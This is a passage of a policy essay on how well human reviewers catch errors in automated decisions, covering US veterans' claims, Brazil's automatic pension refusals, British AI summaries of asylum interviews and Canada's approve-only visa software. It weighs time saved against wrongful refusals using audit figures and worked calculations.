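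Mistakes that leave no visible sign are particularly easy to miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes obviously broken and sometimes defective in a way that didn't show. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. A summary of Joan's file that left out her scan would be a defect of this kind, because nothing in the summary would look wrong.

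The software's opinion can be least useful on the cases it refers to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) selected 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers. This raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but produced no significant gain on the 76 it got wrong. On those 76, people who saw the AI's answers adopted the wrong one more often than not. An office that refers a case because the software is unsure should probably not tell the examiner the software's guess.

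A better display may not make human reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Human review sometimes works. An article in The Parliament Magazine that argues for compulsory tests of human oversight mentions child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But in an experiment its authors ran, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. So an office can't know whether its reviewers catch mistakes until it has tested them.

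### Overrides and unchecked approvals in veterans' claims

Two reports from the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) describe what happens in practice. The department's disability-rating software follows fixed rules and warns staff when a decision appears to break one. Staff can override the warning if the evidence justifies it. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated that staff overrode warnings about 50,800 times in six months of 2024.

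The reviewers found problems in two categories, which made up 26,600 of the overrides. Nearly all of these concerned warnings that a decision counted the same symptoms twice, and the rest concerned unnecessary medical re-examinations. About 9,900 of the 26,600 (37%) were faulty. In 4,700 of those, the staff member was right to override but gave a poor reason. The other 5,200 were wrong decisions, about 20% of the two categories and 10% of all overrides. In one, a veteran received about $16,000 too much.

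Reviewers found that all 46 overrides they sampled from the three remaining categories were justified. The sample was small, and in the agency's own study of one of these categories, only about 64% of overrides were accurate, perhaps because the agency applied a different standard. Even so, staff who overruled the software were usually right, and banning overrides would probably have led to more mistakes. The reviewers looked only at overrides, so we can't tell from the report how often staff accepted a result they should have overridden.

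The other report concerns a person whose job was to check colleagues' decisions, with no AI involved. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes an official in Philadelphia who gave final authorisation to about 85,300 claims in three years, roughly 19 times the national average for the job. The official spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, compared with 21.1 minutes for others. Managers defended the official, saying that these were mostly simple claims that a supervisor had already screened.

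According to the computer's records, however, the official authorised about 15,600 decisions over six months but opened only 28 claim applications, and for about 300 decisions opened no documents at all. About 91% of the documents the official opened were the written decisions, which can't show whether a colleague overlooked part of the claim. Reviewers checked a random sample of 32 decisions, found at least one error in 27, and estimated that 84% of the whole set contained errors. Some of these errors were procedural and made no difference to the veteran, but the reviewers still estimated at least $2.2 million in improper payments.

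The official passed the agency's routine quality checks throughout. The checks covered about three cases a month, less than 1% of the official's work, which the inspector general criticised. But the small sample can't fully explain the passes. If 84% of decisions contain an error, more than 99% of random samples of three will include at least one faulty decision. The monthly checks must have missed the errors or given them little weight, so checking ten times as many cases in the same way might not have helped.

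### What a reviewer needs

Managers at the Philadelphia office had a strong reason not to look closely, because their performance ratings depended on the number of claims completed and this one official supplied between 36% and 56% of the annual target. In October 2023 a district director told the office that it was "not physically possible" to authorise so many claims and do the job properly. The office responded with a limit of eight to ten authorisations an hour, which still allowed only six to eight minutes for each. Any target that counts completed cases rewards reviewers for agreeing with the software, since agreeing is nearly always quicker. A target for how often they agree would be worse, because it would penalise them for finding mistakes.

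Giving reviewers time does not ensure that they read a file, because they can leave it on the screen for twenty minutes without looking at it. They also need the original evidence, since a summary can leave something out. The office can check its logs to see whether reviewers open that evidence.

Reviewers should record their reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it requires writing a paragraph, the office is discouraging corrections. The veterans' agency required a reason for every override but had never published guidance on what a valid reason should contain. All 31 staff members the inspector general asked said such guidance would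 help.

Someone has to read the reasons for overrides. The agency meant to use overrides to improve the software, but in 2019 it removed the procedure for reviewing them, partly because most had been correct. One office later had more than 15,000 waiting for review. Leaving overrides unreviewed wastes information, because a correct override may point to a fault that affects thousands of other claims.

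An office can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors in their ordinary work. The override rate alone isn't enough, because reviewers who change only 1% of recommendations may have excellent software or may not be checking it. Suppose the office plants 50 wrong recommendations and reviewers catch 30, or 60%. If they also catch 120 real errors over the same period, there were probably about 200, so about 80 got through. This estimate is rough, because with only 50 planted errors the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The planted errors also have to resemble the software's real ones, including omissions, and the office must withdraw them before anybody receives a wrong decision.

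### How checking uses up the time saved

Suppose an examiner takes 60 minutes to decide a claim by hand, 50 reading the evidence and 10 writing the decision. Software now recommends and writes a decision immediately. A reviewer who checks that decision properly still needs 50 minutes to read the evidence, plus 5 to compare it with the recommendation. The total is 55 minutes, a saving of only 8%, not counting any time spent correcting mistakes.

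The table assumes that the software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 claims and that correcting each one takes 30 minutes. A full check catches 80% of the mistakes it could find, and a five-minute glance catches 20%.

| Type of check | Average staff time per claim | Mistakes left in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 100 |
| A glance at every claim | 5.6 minutes | 80 |
| A full check of every claim | 57.4 minutes | 20 |
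| A full check of the 20% the software is least sure of | 12.4 minutes | 52 |

If staff fully check every claim, they can complete less than 5% more cases than they did by hand. This applies to any tool that drafts a decision for somebody to check, such as Nevada's for unemployment appeals. If an office says its software has cut the time per case by 90% and a person carefully reviews every decision, at least one of those statements is probably wrong, unless staff used to spend most of their time writing.

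Fully checking the 20% of claims with the lowest confidence scores removes nearly half of the software's mistakes for about a fifth of the staff time, assuming those claims contain 60% of the mistakes. If the scores were useless, those claims would contain only 20% of the mistakes, and 84 mistakes would remain.

Software can also save reviewers time by showing them where to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated ways to check food benefits before a state pays them. In one, a statistical model picks out the risky cases, and reviewers spend 10 minutes searching each part of the file, with a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. In another, an AI compares the documents with the caseworker's entries and flags specific discrepancies, each of which takes 5 minutes to check. Using the risk model alone cost about seven times as much as combining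 it with the flags.

These results depend on assumed rates, including that the AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that 80% of its flags would be right. Chohlas-Wood notes that generative AI's ability to find such errors is still largely unproven. At the assumed rates, and with an 80% chance that the reviewer corrects a genuine error, a reviewer working through flags would fix one error about every 8 minutes. If one in ten parts of a file contained an error, a reviewer searching without flags would need 200 minutes to fix one.

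The AI in the simulation could flag only what left a trace in the documents, so it could not flag wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. But Joan's missing scan might well leave a trace. If her surgeon's letter mentions the scan, software could flag that it is not in the file, and an examiner could call the hospital.

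## Results in benefits claims

Brazil's national social security institute, INSS, uses software on a large scale to refuse claims as well as approve them, so it has accepted the risk of wrongful automatic refusals, which approve-only automation avoids. Its own auditors, the federal comptroller and the national audit court have all examined the results, and their findings allow at least a rough comparison between the time saved and the mistakes made.

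### How the Brazilian software decides

An applicant for a survivor's pension, for example, fills in an online form and may attach documents. The software compares the answers with government databases, mainly a national register of jobs and contributions, and flags anything that matters to the claim, such as too few years of contributions. It then uses the flags, the answers and the types of attached documents to select one of several hundred stored scenarios, each with a fixed action. Depending on the scenario, the software requests more documents, grants the claim, refuses it or passes it to staff. *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), an audit by the comptroller, CGU, explains that the software records the type of each attached document but does not read the document itself.

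INSS began making automatic decisions in 2017 with old-age pensions for urban workers, and added maternity pay and pensions based on years of contributions in 2018. According to the comptroller, CGU, it did not plan the change or identify its risks beforehand. Between 2021 and 2022, automatic grants rose from 285,989 to 455,829, while automatic refusals rose from 204,275 to 869,558, or from 42% of automatic decisions to 66%. CGU warned that some of the rules behind the increase in refusals could cause wrongful refusals.

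One likely reason for the imbalance is that refusals are easier to program. An applicant must meet every condition to get a pension but is ineligible after failing just one, so a program with partial information can refuse many people whom it could not safely approve. It may still refuse an eligible person if it is wrong about the one condition it checked.

INSS had no complete description of what its software did. *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios*, an internal INSS audit published in January 2026, covered six types of benefit. In October 2025, the auditors found 623 scenarios for these benefits in the database, 536 of them active, but the database gave only an abbreviation and a name for each. The office that ran the system had no document listing the scenarios and explaining how they worked.

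### Two error rates that do not add up to a third

The audit court examined refusals by staff in 2023 and refusals by software between January and May 2024. It judged 13.2% of the staff's refusals and 10.94% of the software's to be wrongful, according to Folhapress, a Brazilian news agency. Aroldo Cedraz, who led the case at the court, considered both rates above the acceptable maximum.

The two rates, 10.94% and 13.2%, are shares of different groups, so adding them doesn't give an overall rate. If the groups were pooled, the combined rate would lie between the two. Imenes (2025), in a newspaper report, added the rates and concluded that 24.14% of refusals were wrongful.

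These figures don't establish that the software was more accurate than the staff, because they cover different periods and different cases. Claims with complicated documents go to staff, and the court expected automation to leave them with a growing proportion of difficult claims.

The way INSS managed its staff may also have raised their error rate. The institute pays more to employees who meet productivity targets, and Cedraz said that counting completed cases could push them to refuse claims, because refusal looks like the quickest solution. Few employees had reason to expect a check, since Imenes reports that 57% of those who completed a claim in 2021 had none of their work reviewed, and that reviewers checked only about 0.2% of the claims completed by the rest. The 13.2% rate therefore describes staff working under these incentives, and better targets might lower it without any software.

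INSS responded that its own quality programme had checked nearly 30,000 cases in a year and upheld the final decision in 91.8% of them. This is consistent with the court's finding because the 91.8% covers grants as well as refusals, and grants may be right more often. If half of decisions are refusals, and 13.2% of refusals and 3% of grants are wrong, the overall error rate is about 8%. The court also found errors in the quality programme itself, where supervisors had wrongly upheld or rejected a decision in 7.5% of a sample.

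The software's 10.94% error rate may well be an underestimate. Folhapress reports that a further 28.64% of the cases contained inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal. The audit also left out means-tested assistance and disability benefits, and disability claims are among the hardest to decide because of the medical evidence involved.

### Refusals that rest on a misunderstood question

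INSS's internal auditors show much more clearly how the software goes wrong. In the first half of 2025, the software decided 543,419 claims for the six benefits and refused 280,231 of them, or 52%. The auditors read 261 of the refusals in detail and found that 110, or 42%, rested on answers that conflicted with the applicant's own documents or with the national register.

Many of the conflicts came from the form. In one case, an adult applied on behalf of an 11-year-old whose parent had died. The form asked for "your" relationship to the dead person, and the adult, answering for themselves, said they were a child over 21. It then asked whether "you" had a disability, and the adult truthfully said no. The software refused the claim because adult children without a disability don't qualify. The auditors point out that a representative in this position could get a proper assessment only by giving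 untrue answers.

Other applicants said that a dependant was "emancipated", a legal status that ends a child's right to the pension. The dependants were 12, nine and one year old, all too young for that status. Several people answered that they had no documents proving a relationship with the person who died, but then attached such documents. The software relied on the answer and did not send the attachments on for anyone to read.

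| Benefit | Refusals read | Claims with contradictory answers | Refusals resting on inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor's pension | 60 | 37 | 46 |
| Benefit for prisoners' families | 56 | 33 | 35 |
| Maternity pay | 50 | 28 | 2 |
| Retirement pensions | 95 | 22 | 27 |
| Total | 261 | 120 | 110 |

The last figure for retirement pensions is the total minus the figures for the other benefits. In three of the four rows, the audit counts more refusals based on inconsistent answers than claims with contradictory answers, so the auditors may have used a broader definition in the last column. The total of 110 is best treated as approximate.

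In the maternity row, a claimant's mistake did harm only when the software relied on her answer instead of the national register. Many women misreported their employment category, but the software took the category from the register, so the mistake was harmless. The two women who lost out had said that they did not stop working after the birth. The software refused them immediately without checking the register, which showed that both had stopped.

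An inconsistent answer does not prove that a refusal was wrong. A member of staff later awarded the benefit to one of these two women, but the other was ineligible for a different reason. Of the 261 applicants, 78 applied again and 15 eventually succeeded, each time because a person decided the new claim. The number of wrong refusals is probably well above 15, since most of the 261 did not reapply during the period the auditors examined. It could be anywhere from 15 to 110, or even higher, because a refusal based on consistent answers can also be wrong.

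The 42% can't be applied to all 280,231 refusals either. The auditors read between 35 and 60 refusals for each of the five main benefits, whatever each benefit's share of the total. If survivors' pensions make up a small part of all refusals, the overall percentage would be lower.

### Is the speed worth these mistakes?

The break-even calculation requires the share of entitled people whom the software refuses, but the Brazilian figures give the share of refusals that were wrong. The internal audit's totals allow a rough conversion. If all 263,188 automatic grants in the first half of 2025 were correct and 10.94% of the refusals were wrong, the software would have refused about 31,000 of 294,000 entitled people, or 10%. If instead 40% of the refusals were wrong, it would have refused 30% of entitled people.

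In the earlier example, where software saved seven months, the break-even rate was 23%. With those inputs, the software would be clearly worth using at the lower figure and clearly not at the higher one. The inputs were invented, and those for Brazilian claims may be quite different. But the range is wide enough that INSS can't tell whether its automatic refusals do more good than harm until someone properly re-decides a random sample of them.

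Many of these mistakes could be prevented without slowing decisions. The software has the child's date of birth, so it could reject the answer that a one-year-old is emancipated as quickly as it now accepts it. It already checks the register for some maternity questions and could do so for the one about stopping work. The auditors recommended an automatic age check and clearer wording on the form. Neither should make anybody wait longer, so an office should make fixes like these before it considers how many errors a shorter wait would justify.

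Other fixes do add delay. Farm workers in Brazil can declare their own years of work, and the software looks for confirmation in government records. If it finds none, INSS's rules require a person to examine the claim and, if necessary, give the applicant at least 30 days to send documents. The auditors identified nine claims that the software refused without either step. At least two of these applicants would have had enough years for a pension if they could have proved the unconfirmed ones. An extra month or two is a small burden for someone who would otherwise be refused, although each of these cases also takes staff time and slightly delays everyone else.

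The faults persisted because INSS was slow to act on warnings. The comptroller had reported the confusing maternity question in 2023, and it was still causing refusals in 2025. The institute's only performance indicator for automation was the share of claims the software completed, with a target of 55% by the end of 2025. The indicator counted refusals and correct payments equally. In March 2025 INSS created a pilot programme to check the quality of automatic decisions, but it had produced no results when the auditors finished their tests. The departments responsible did not dispute the findings, and the auditors gave them 180 days to carry out the recommendations.

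### Letters that do not explain the refusal

Only 20 of the 261 files contained all the records that INSS's general rules require. The missing records are a procedural error, though a separate INSS rule on automation allowed the software to omit some of them. Without them, applicants could not see which years of work the software had ignored. In some survivors' claims, the letter stated that the applicant's documents did not prove the relationship, although neither a person nor the software had read them. The problem was a wrong answer on the form, but an applicant who believed the letter might spend weeks looking for better documents.

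The worst case was a pension for children born with disabilities caused by the Zika virus. The software decided 563 of these claims in six months and refused 541. INSS's regulation on automation did not mention this pension. The auditors read 36 of the refusals and found no reason in any of the files. In 24 of the 36, the family had answered no to "Optou pelo B60?" ("Did you opt for B60?"). B60 is INSS's internal code for the pension they were applying for.

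Some of these families may have been ineligible anyway, because the pension is open only to children who already receive a particular assistance benefit. Neither the families nor someone checking the software can tell from the files.

### Grants that may be too small

Automatic approval can also harm applicants if the software sets their benefit below what they are due. When a person applies for a retirement pension, INSS's website displays an estimate based on all the work in the national register. The software then calculates the actual pension from confirmed periods only. Of 60 automatic grants that INSS's auditors examined, 29 were lower than the estimate and 20 were higher. In the case with the largest shortfall, the estimate was 5,776 reais a month and the pension was 2,539.

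The estimate may not be the right amount, since some of the unconfirmed work may never have happened. But applicants had no chance to prove they had done the work before the software set their pensions. The auditors also counted 1,294 requests to revise automatic retirement pensions, and in 1,148 of them the pensioner said the amount was wrong. This is weak evidence of how often the amounts were wrong, because people who are happy with their pension rarely ask for a revision.

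The audit court reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. According to Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026), the court found that the system put speed ahead of paying people the best pension available to them. It gave INSS 180 days to start paying pensioners the undisputed amount and to notify them of any problem that, once solved, could increase the payment. This is better than choosing between a fast pension and a correct one, because pensioners have money to live on while they look for an old employment contract, and INSS does not have to pay for work that nobody has confirmed.

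The software also makes errors in the applicant's favour. It sometimes accepted a listing in the national register of fishermen as proof that somebody had worked on a farm. None of the Brazilian audits' error rates covers false grants, so it is impossible to say how common these are.

### How the queue halved

The number of claims waiting at INSS fell from 3.13 million in February 2026 to 1.55 million in July, according to O Popular (2026), a Brazilian newspaper. The number of people who had waited more than 45 days, the legal limit, fell from 1.88 million in January to 374,000 in July. If INSS kept deciding claims at the rate it had reached by May, Little's law implies an average wait of roughly five weeks with July's backlog, compared with ten with February's.

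The newspaper describes the fall as the result of a push to clear the queue before the elections, in which both refusals and grants increased. An office can empty a queue quickly by refusing people, so the obvious suspicion is that INSS became harsher. The monthly averages don't support it:

| | 2021 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims granted per month | 396,300 | 683,800 |
| Claims refused per month | 401,500 | 668,600 |
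| Share refused | 50.3% | 49.4% |

Refusals rose by two thirds and grants rose slightly more, so the share of claims refused barely changed. The institute therefore did not halve its queue by refusing a much larger share of claims than it did five years earlier. The share may have fluctuated in the years between, however, and a stable share doesn't prove stable accuracy. If a larger proportion of applicants were entitled in 2026 than in 2021, a refusal rate of 49% would mean more mistakes.

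Even at a constant error rate, a faster office sends out more wrongful refusals each month. If 11% of refusals were wrong in both periods, there would have been about 44,000 wrongful refusals a month in 2021 and 74,000 in 2026. Some of the extra refusals would have gone to people in the queue anyway, only later. A quicker decision may even help these people, because they can challenge it sooner. But tribunals and staff still have to handle all the challenges at once.

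It is unclear how much of the fall in the queue came from software. Grupo JML reports that the audit court found the goals of shorter queues and faster decisions only partly met. The court blamed staff shortages and old computer systems, including one from the 1990s. INSS finished moving to newer systems in 2026, but the court had too little evidence to tell whether they performed better. The share of benefits granted automatically had also stopped rising. The court's evidence presumably predates most of this year's fall, so the new systems may have contributed more than the court could detect. But extra effort by staff before an election is at least as plausible an explanation.

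Repeat claims make the software's contribution harder to measure. Of the 261 people in the internal audit's sample, 30% applied again, and one person applied ten times in six months. In the earlier single-examiner example, a return rate of 12% was enough to make the faster process slower overall than the original. The effect in Brazil is probably smaller, because the software may also decide the second claim, which takes no staff time. But the institute's performance indicator counts each refusal by the software as a completed claim, even if the same person is refused ten times and never receives a pension.

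### Faster offices in the United States

In 2026 Nevada began using a program that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals. The program takes about five minutes to write a draft, compared with about three hours for a referee, the official who decides the appeal. But the referee still has to check the draft against the evidence. If that takes an hour, the time for each ruling falls from 180 minutes to 65, a reduction of 64%, compared with 97% if no check were needed. If the referee also spends two hours preparing and holding the hearing, the time for the whole case is cut by 38%.

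That could still shorten the queue considerably if writing the rulings is what holds up appeals. But mistakes at this stage are particularly serious, because an appeal is supposed to correct errors in the first decision, and someone who wrongly loses one has fewer chances left. The state should therefore judge the program by comparing how often referees sign wrong rulings with and without a draft.

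American veterans' disability claims are also being processed faster than before. Software gathers evidence for these claims and staff decide them, unlike the program that approves some death benefits by itself. But the faster processing doesn't prove that the software was responsible, since more staff or a simpler mix of claims would have the same effect.

The US Social Security Administration has reduced its pending disability claims by a third, from 1.27 million to about 853,000. People disagree about whether the cause is better technology, fewer applications or quicker refusals. Any one of these could be enough. Suppose an office receives and decides 200,000 claims a month. If applications drop by 10% and the office keeps deciding claims at the same rate, its backlog shrinks by 20,000 a month, and in 21 months it will have fallen by as much as Social Security's did.

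The three possible causes would have different effects. Better technology should raise the number of decisions per year of staff time. Fewer applications would reduce the backlog without changing that number. If examiners were refusing people after a quicker look at the evidence, the number would also rise, but the approval rate should fall and a larger share of refusals should be overturned on appeal.

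Approval rates can mislead because the mix of applicants can change. If people with weak claims stopped applying, the approval rate should rise, so a steady rate could mean that decisions had become harsher. If the process became so difficult that seriously ill people gave up, the backlog would fall and the agency would look more efficient, but more people would go without benefits they were entitled to. Re-deciding samples of refusals from before and after the backlog fell would show whether wrongful refusals had become more common. Appeals will also provide some evidence, but only after a year or more.

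## Results in visas and asylum

Brazil lets software refuse pensions, but the British and Canadian immigration departments say their software cannot refuse anybody. Mistakes in visa and asylum decisions can be much harder to undo. Brazil's social security agency, INSS, can pay arrears to a pensioner it wrongly refused, but Britain may deport a refugee it wrongly refused. Governments also worry more about wrongly approving applications, because an approval can admit somebody dangerous. An asylum claim may also depend almost entirely on what the applicant says in an interview, rather than on evidence like the scan in Joan's claim.

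### The British pilots

In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested two decision-support tools with asylum caseworkers. One summarises an applicant's interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's notes on conditions in the applicant's country and summarises what it finds. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results.

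| | Transcript summariser | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time caseworkers had spent reviewing a transcript, so the average review must have dropped from about 72 minutes to 49. Caseworkers recorded the times themselves, knowing whether they had the tool, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available, so the true savings could be noticeably larger or smaller.

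The government then announced that AI could save "up to an hour per case", according to EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, an article on a British immigration-law website. An hour equals the sum of the two tools' separate savings, 23 and 37 minutes, but different offices tested the tools, so nobody had measured the saving for a caseworker who used both.

The Home Office also concluded that neither tool affected the quality of decisions, because reviewers found that a similar share of sampled decisions met the standard with and without the tool. It did not publish the sample size. Even a check of all 429 summariser cases could have missed a considerable drop in quality. Only 52% of asylum decisions met the department's own standards in 2024, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*, and at that rate chance alone could produce a gap of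 11 percentage points between groups of 334 and 95 cases.

The bigger weakness is that specialists in the pilot read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested how caseworkers use checked summaries, and it cannot show whether they would notice that a summary had left out an arrest. The 23 minutes also exclude the specialists' time.

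### What happened after the rollout

The Home Office gave all asylum decision-makers the search tool from July 2025 and the summariser from April 2026. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tools, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that both run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, so the error rates below apply only to the present version.

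When a member of Parliament asked about error rates, the minister's written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), repeated the pilot's figures. Better figures now exist from live cases. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% of them. Of 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed again, or 15% of the original 203.

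These percentages aren't directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the specialists may have used a different standard. According to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a summary fails if it is useless for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score for that cannot fail a summary by itself. Some summaries with serious omissions may therefore have passed, although a specialist could still reject one as useless if it missed the central event.

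Open Rights Group complains that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. That percentage is right only if there were about 70,000 summaries in four months, which may be far too many, since Britain made only about 135,000 first decisions in all of 2025. In any case, the precision of an estimated error rate depends on the number of cases checked and hardly at all on the share. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate at the first review was probably between 16% and 28%.

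A more serious problem is that summaries now go to caseworkers unchecked, whereas a specialist checked them first during the pilot. An inbox for reporting mistakes received seven reports in four months, but if even 15% of summaries were unfit, caseworkers must have received thousands of bad ones. They may have noticed the faults and relied on the transcript without telling anyone, or they may not have noticed.

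The search tool gets less scrutiny. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it, but by August the next minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

Ministers' main reassurance is that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. This is hard to reconcile with the time saved. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved are time spent reviewing the transcript, so caseworkers save time only to the extent that they use the summary instead. The reassurance and the saving could both be true if caseworkers read the transcript once and then use the summary as a reminder weeks later, when writing the decision. The Home Office could find out by checking how often caseworkers open the transcript and for how long, as the VA's inspector general did with the official in Philadelphia.

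### Summarising testimony

Many refugees cannot bring documents that prove what happened to them, so a caseworker has to judge whether the account is believable, partly by looking for contradictions. A summary can interfere with this judgement even if it contains no invented facts. If an applicant says that soldiers came "in March, or maybe later" and the summary gives the date as March, a later reference to April may look like a lie.

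The transcript may already contain errors. Public Law Project's *Cultural Linguistic and Procedural Barriers* (2026) analyses 271 decisions of the tribunal that hears second appeals and lists mistakes in interpreting dialect and language that changed the outcome of a case. A summariser that reads only the transcript will repeat such a mistake in fluent English. According to an essay published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, people often describe trauma in fragments, which a polished summary may hide.

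The Dutch authorities use software that finds similar asylum claims. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity that works with refugees, warns that officials may suspect an applicant of copying if their account resembles earlier claims, and may think the account unlikely if it doesn't.

Applicants are best placed to notice an error in the summary. They may correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that AI was used. Three barristers argued in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) that failing to tell applicants is likely to be unlawful, because fairness requires the department to disclose the use of AI and show them the summary.

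The barristers also concluded that a decision could be unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary that omitted relevant evidence or got an important fact wrong. The department could also breach its duty to make reasonable enquiries if it did not properly test the tools. The barristers found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material. The minister later said that caseworkers must do so, which partly addresses this concern if the requirement is enforced. Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion, which is legal argument that a court could disagree with.

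An independent inspection may follow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), WIRED reported in October that the borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for the following year. The Home Office told WIRED that it would publish updated evaluations.

### How many mistakes would cancel the gain?

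Saving an hour on a claim makes little difference to somebody who waits for months, unless staff use that hour to decide more claims. At the end of 2025, 64,426 people were waiting for a first decision, according to the Morning Star, a British newspaper. The Asylum Information Database's *Overview of statistical practice* records that the Home Office made 135,151 first decisions that year. Little's law then implies an average wait of nearly six months.

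Suppose each claim takes twelve hours of a caseworker's time. Saving one of those hours would let the same staff decide 9% more claims, or about 12,000 a year. If the number of applications stayed the same, the wait would be about a month shorter after a year.

In the earlier asylum example, an uncorrected refusal did as much harm as 600 months of waiting. At that rate, each extra percentage point of false denials harms the average entitled applicant as much as nearly five more months of waiting. Saving a month therefore offsets a rise in false denials of about a fifth of a percentage point. If 15% of summaries are unfit, the benefit of saving a month disappears once about one in seventy unfit summaries leads a caseworker to refuse a refugee who would otherwise have been approved. The pilot was far too small to detect an effect of that size.

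The inputs to this calculation are invented, and better appeals would make the result more favourable. The tools might also prevent mistakes. Britain's National Audit Office found "significant" or "fail" errors in 42% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025, before either tool was in general use. Not all of these errors mean the outcome was wrong, but staff could clearly be much more accurate. If the search tool found a policy note that a hurried caseworker would have missed, it could be worth having even if it saved no time. The Home Office should therefore measure the tools mainly by their effect on accuracy, for which it has the weakest evidence.

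So far there is little sign of faster decisions. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year before, and that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. Asylum claims fell by 21% in the year to June, and the average can rise because staff are finishing old cases, so these figures don't show that the summariser slowed anyone down.

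### How the queue moved to the tribunal

The Home Office had already sped up first decisions in 2025, when the number of people waiting for one fell from 124,802 to 64,426. Software can explain little of this fall, because the summariser was not yet in use and the search tool did not reach all decision-makers until July. But the year is a good test of how faster first decisions affect everyone else in the system.

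Refusals rose from 46,000 in 2024 to about 80,000, and the share of claims refused rose from 53% to 59%. If the share had stayed at 53%, there would still have been about 72,000 refusals. So roughly three quarters of the increase came from deciding more claims, and a quarter from refusing a larger share of them.

A higher refusal rate does not prove that caseworkers became careless, because changes in applicants' home countries can raise it even if every decision is correct. EIN's *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026* (2026) reports that the proportion of Syrians granted asylum fell from 98% to 10%, presumably because the government that many of them had fled collapsed in December 2024.

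Over the same year, open asylum appeals nearly doubled, from 41,987 to 80,333, according to Quinn (2026). One appeal can cover a whole family, and Right to Remain, a charity that helps migrants, estimates in *What we know so far about the new 24-week timetable* that the 80,000 appeals involve roughly 105,000 people. At that ratio, the tribunal's queue grew by about 50,000 people while the Home Office's shrank by 60,000, so the total number of people waiting fell by only about 10,000.

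The faster decisions benefited applicants whom the Home Office approved, but those it wrongly refused may have gained nothing. The average appeal lengthened from nearly 50 weeks in the spring of 2025 to 63 weeks by the end of the year, so a refugee who eventually won could spend an extra three months at the tribunal, about as much time as the faster first decision had saved.

Judges allowed 36% of appeals in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 46% a year earlier. The rate may have fallen because first decisions improved, because the tribunal became stricter, or because people with weaker cases appealed. If judges allowed 36% of the 80,333 open appeals, about 29,000 would succeed. Some would succeed because of new evidence or changed circumstances, but many of the successful applicants should probably have had their status more than a year earlier.

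Jones (2026) reports in *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* that the queue had reached 90,341 appeals by the end of June 2026. It was still growing, but at about half the previous year's pace. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) helps to explain the slowdown, as the tribunal received 21% fewer immigration and asylum appeals between April and June than a year before and completed 30% more. Because the tribunal is the bottleneck, saving an hour on first decisions helps people the Home Office will approve but mostly sends those it will refuse to a longer queue sooner.

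### Canada's automatic approvals

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses approve-only automation for one part of the visitor visa decision. Applicants must be eligible, which includes convincing the department that they will leave at the end of their visit, and admissible, which means no security or criminal ground bars them. The software can approve eligibility for routine applications, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. If the software does not approve eligibility, an officer assesses the whole application.

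IRCC started with applications from China and India in 2018 and extended the system to every other country in January 2022. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, states that none of its systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

Splitting the decision between software and an officer limits the harm from a false grant. The software may approve a tourist who overstays, but an officer still checks whether the applicant has a record of violence. IRCC automates more where it considers the risk lower. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two schemes in which software can issue the final approval: the electronic travel authorisation and a temporary programme for Ukrainians. For refugees with private sponsors, software can approve only the sponsor, and an officer assesses the refugee.

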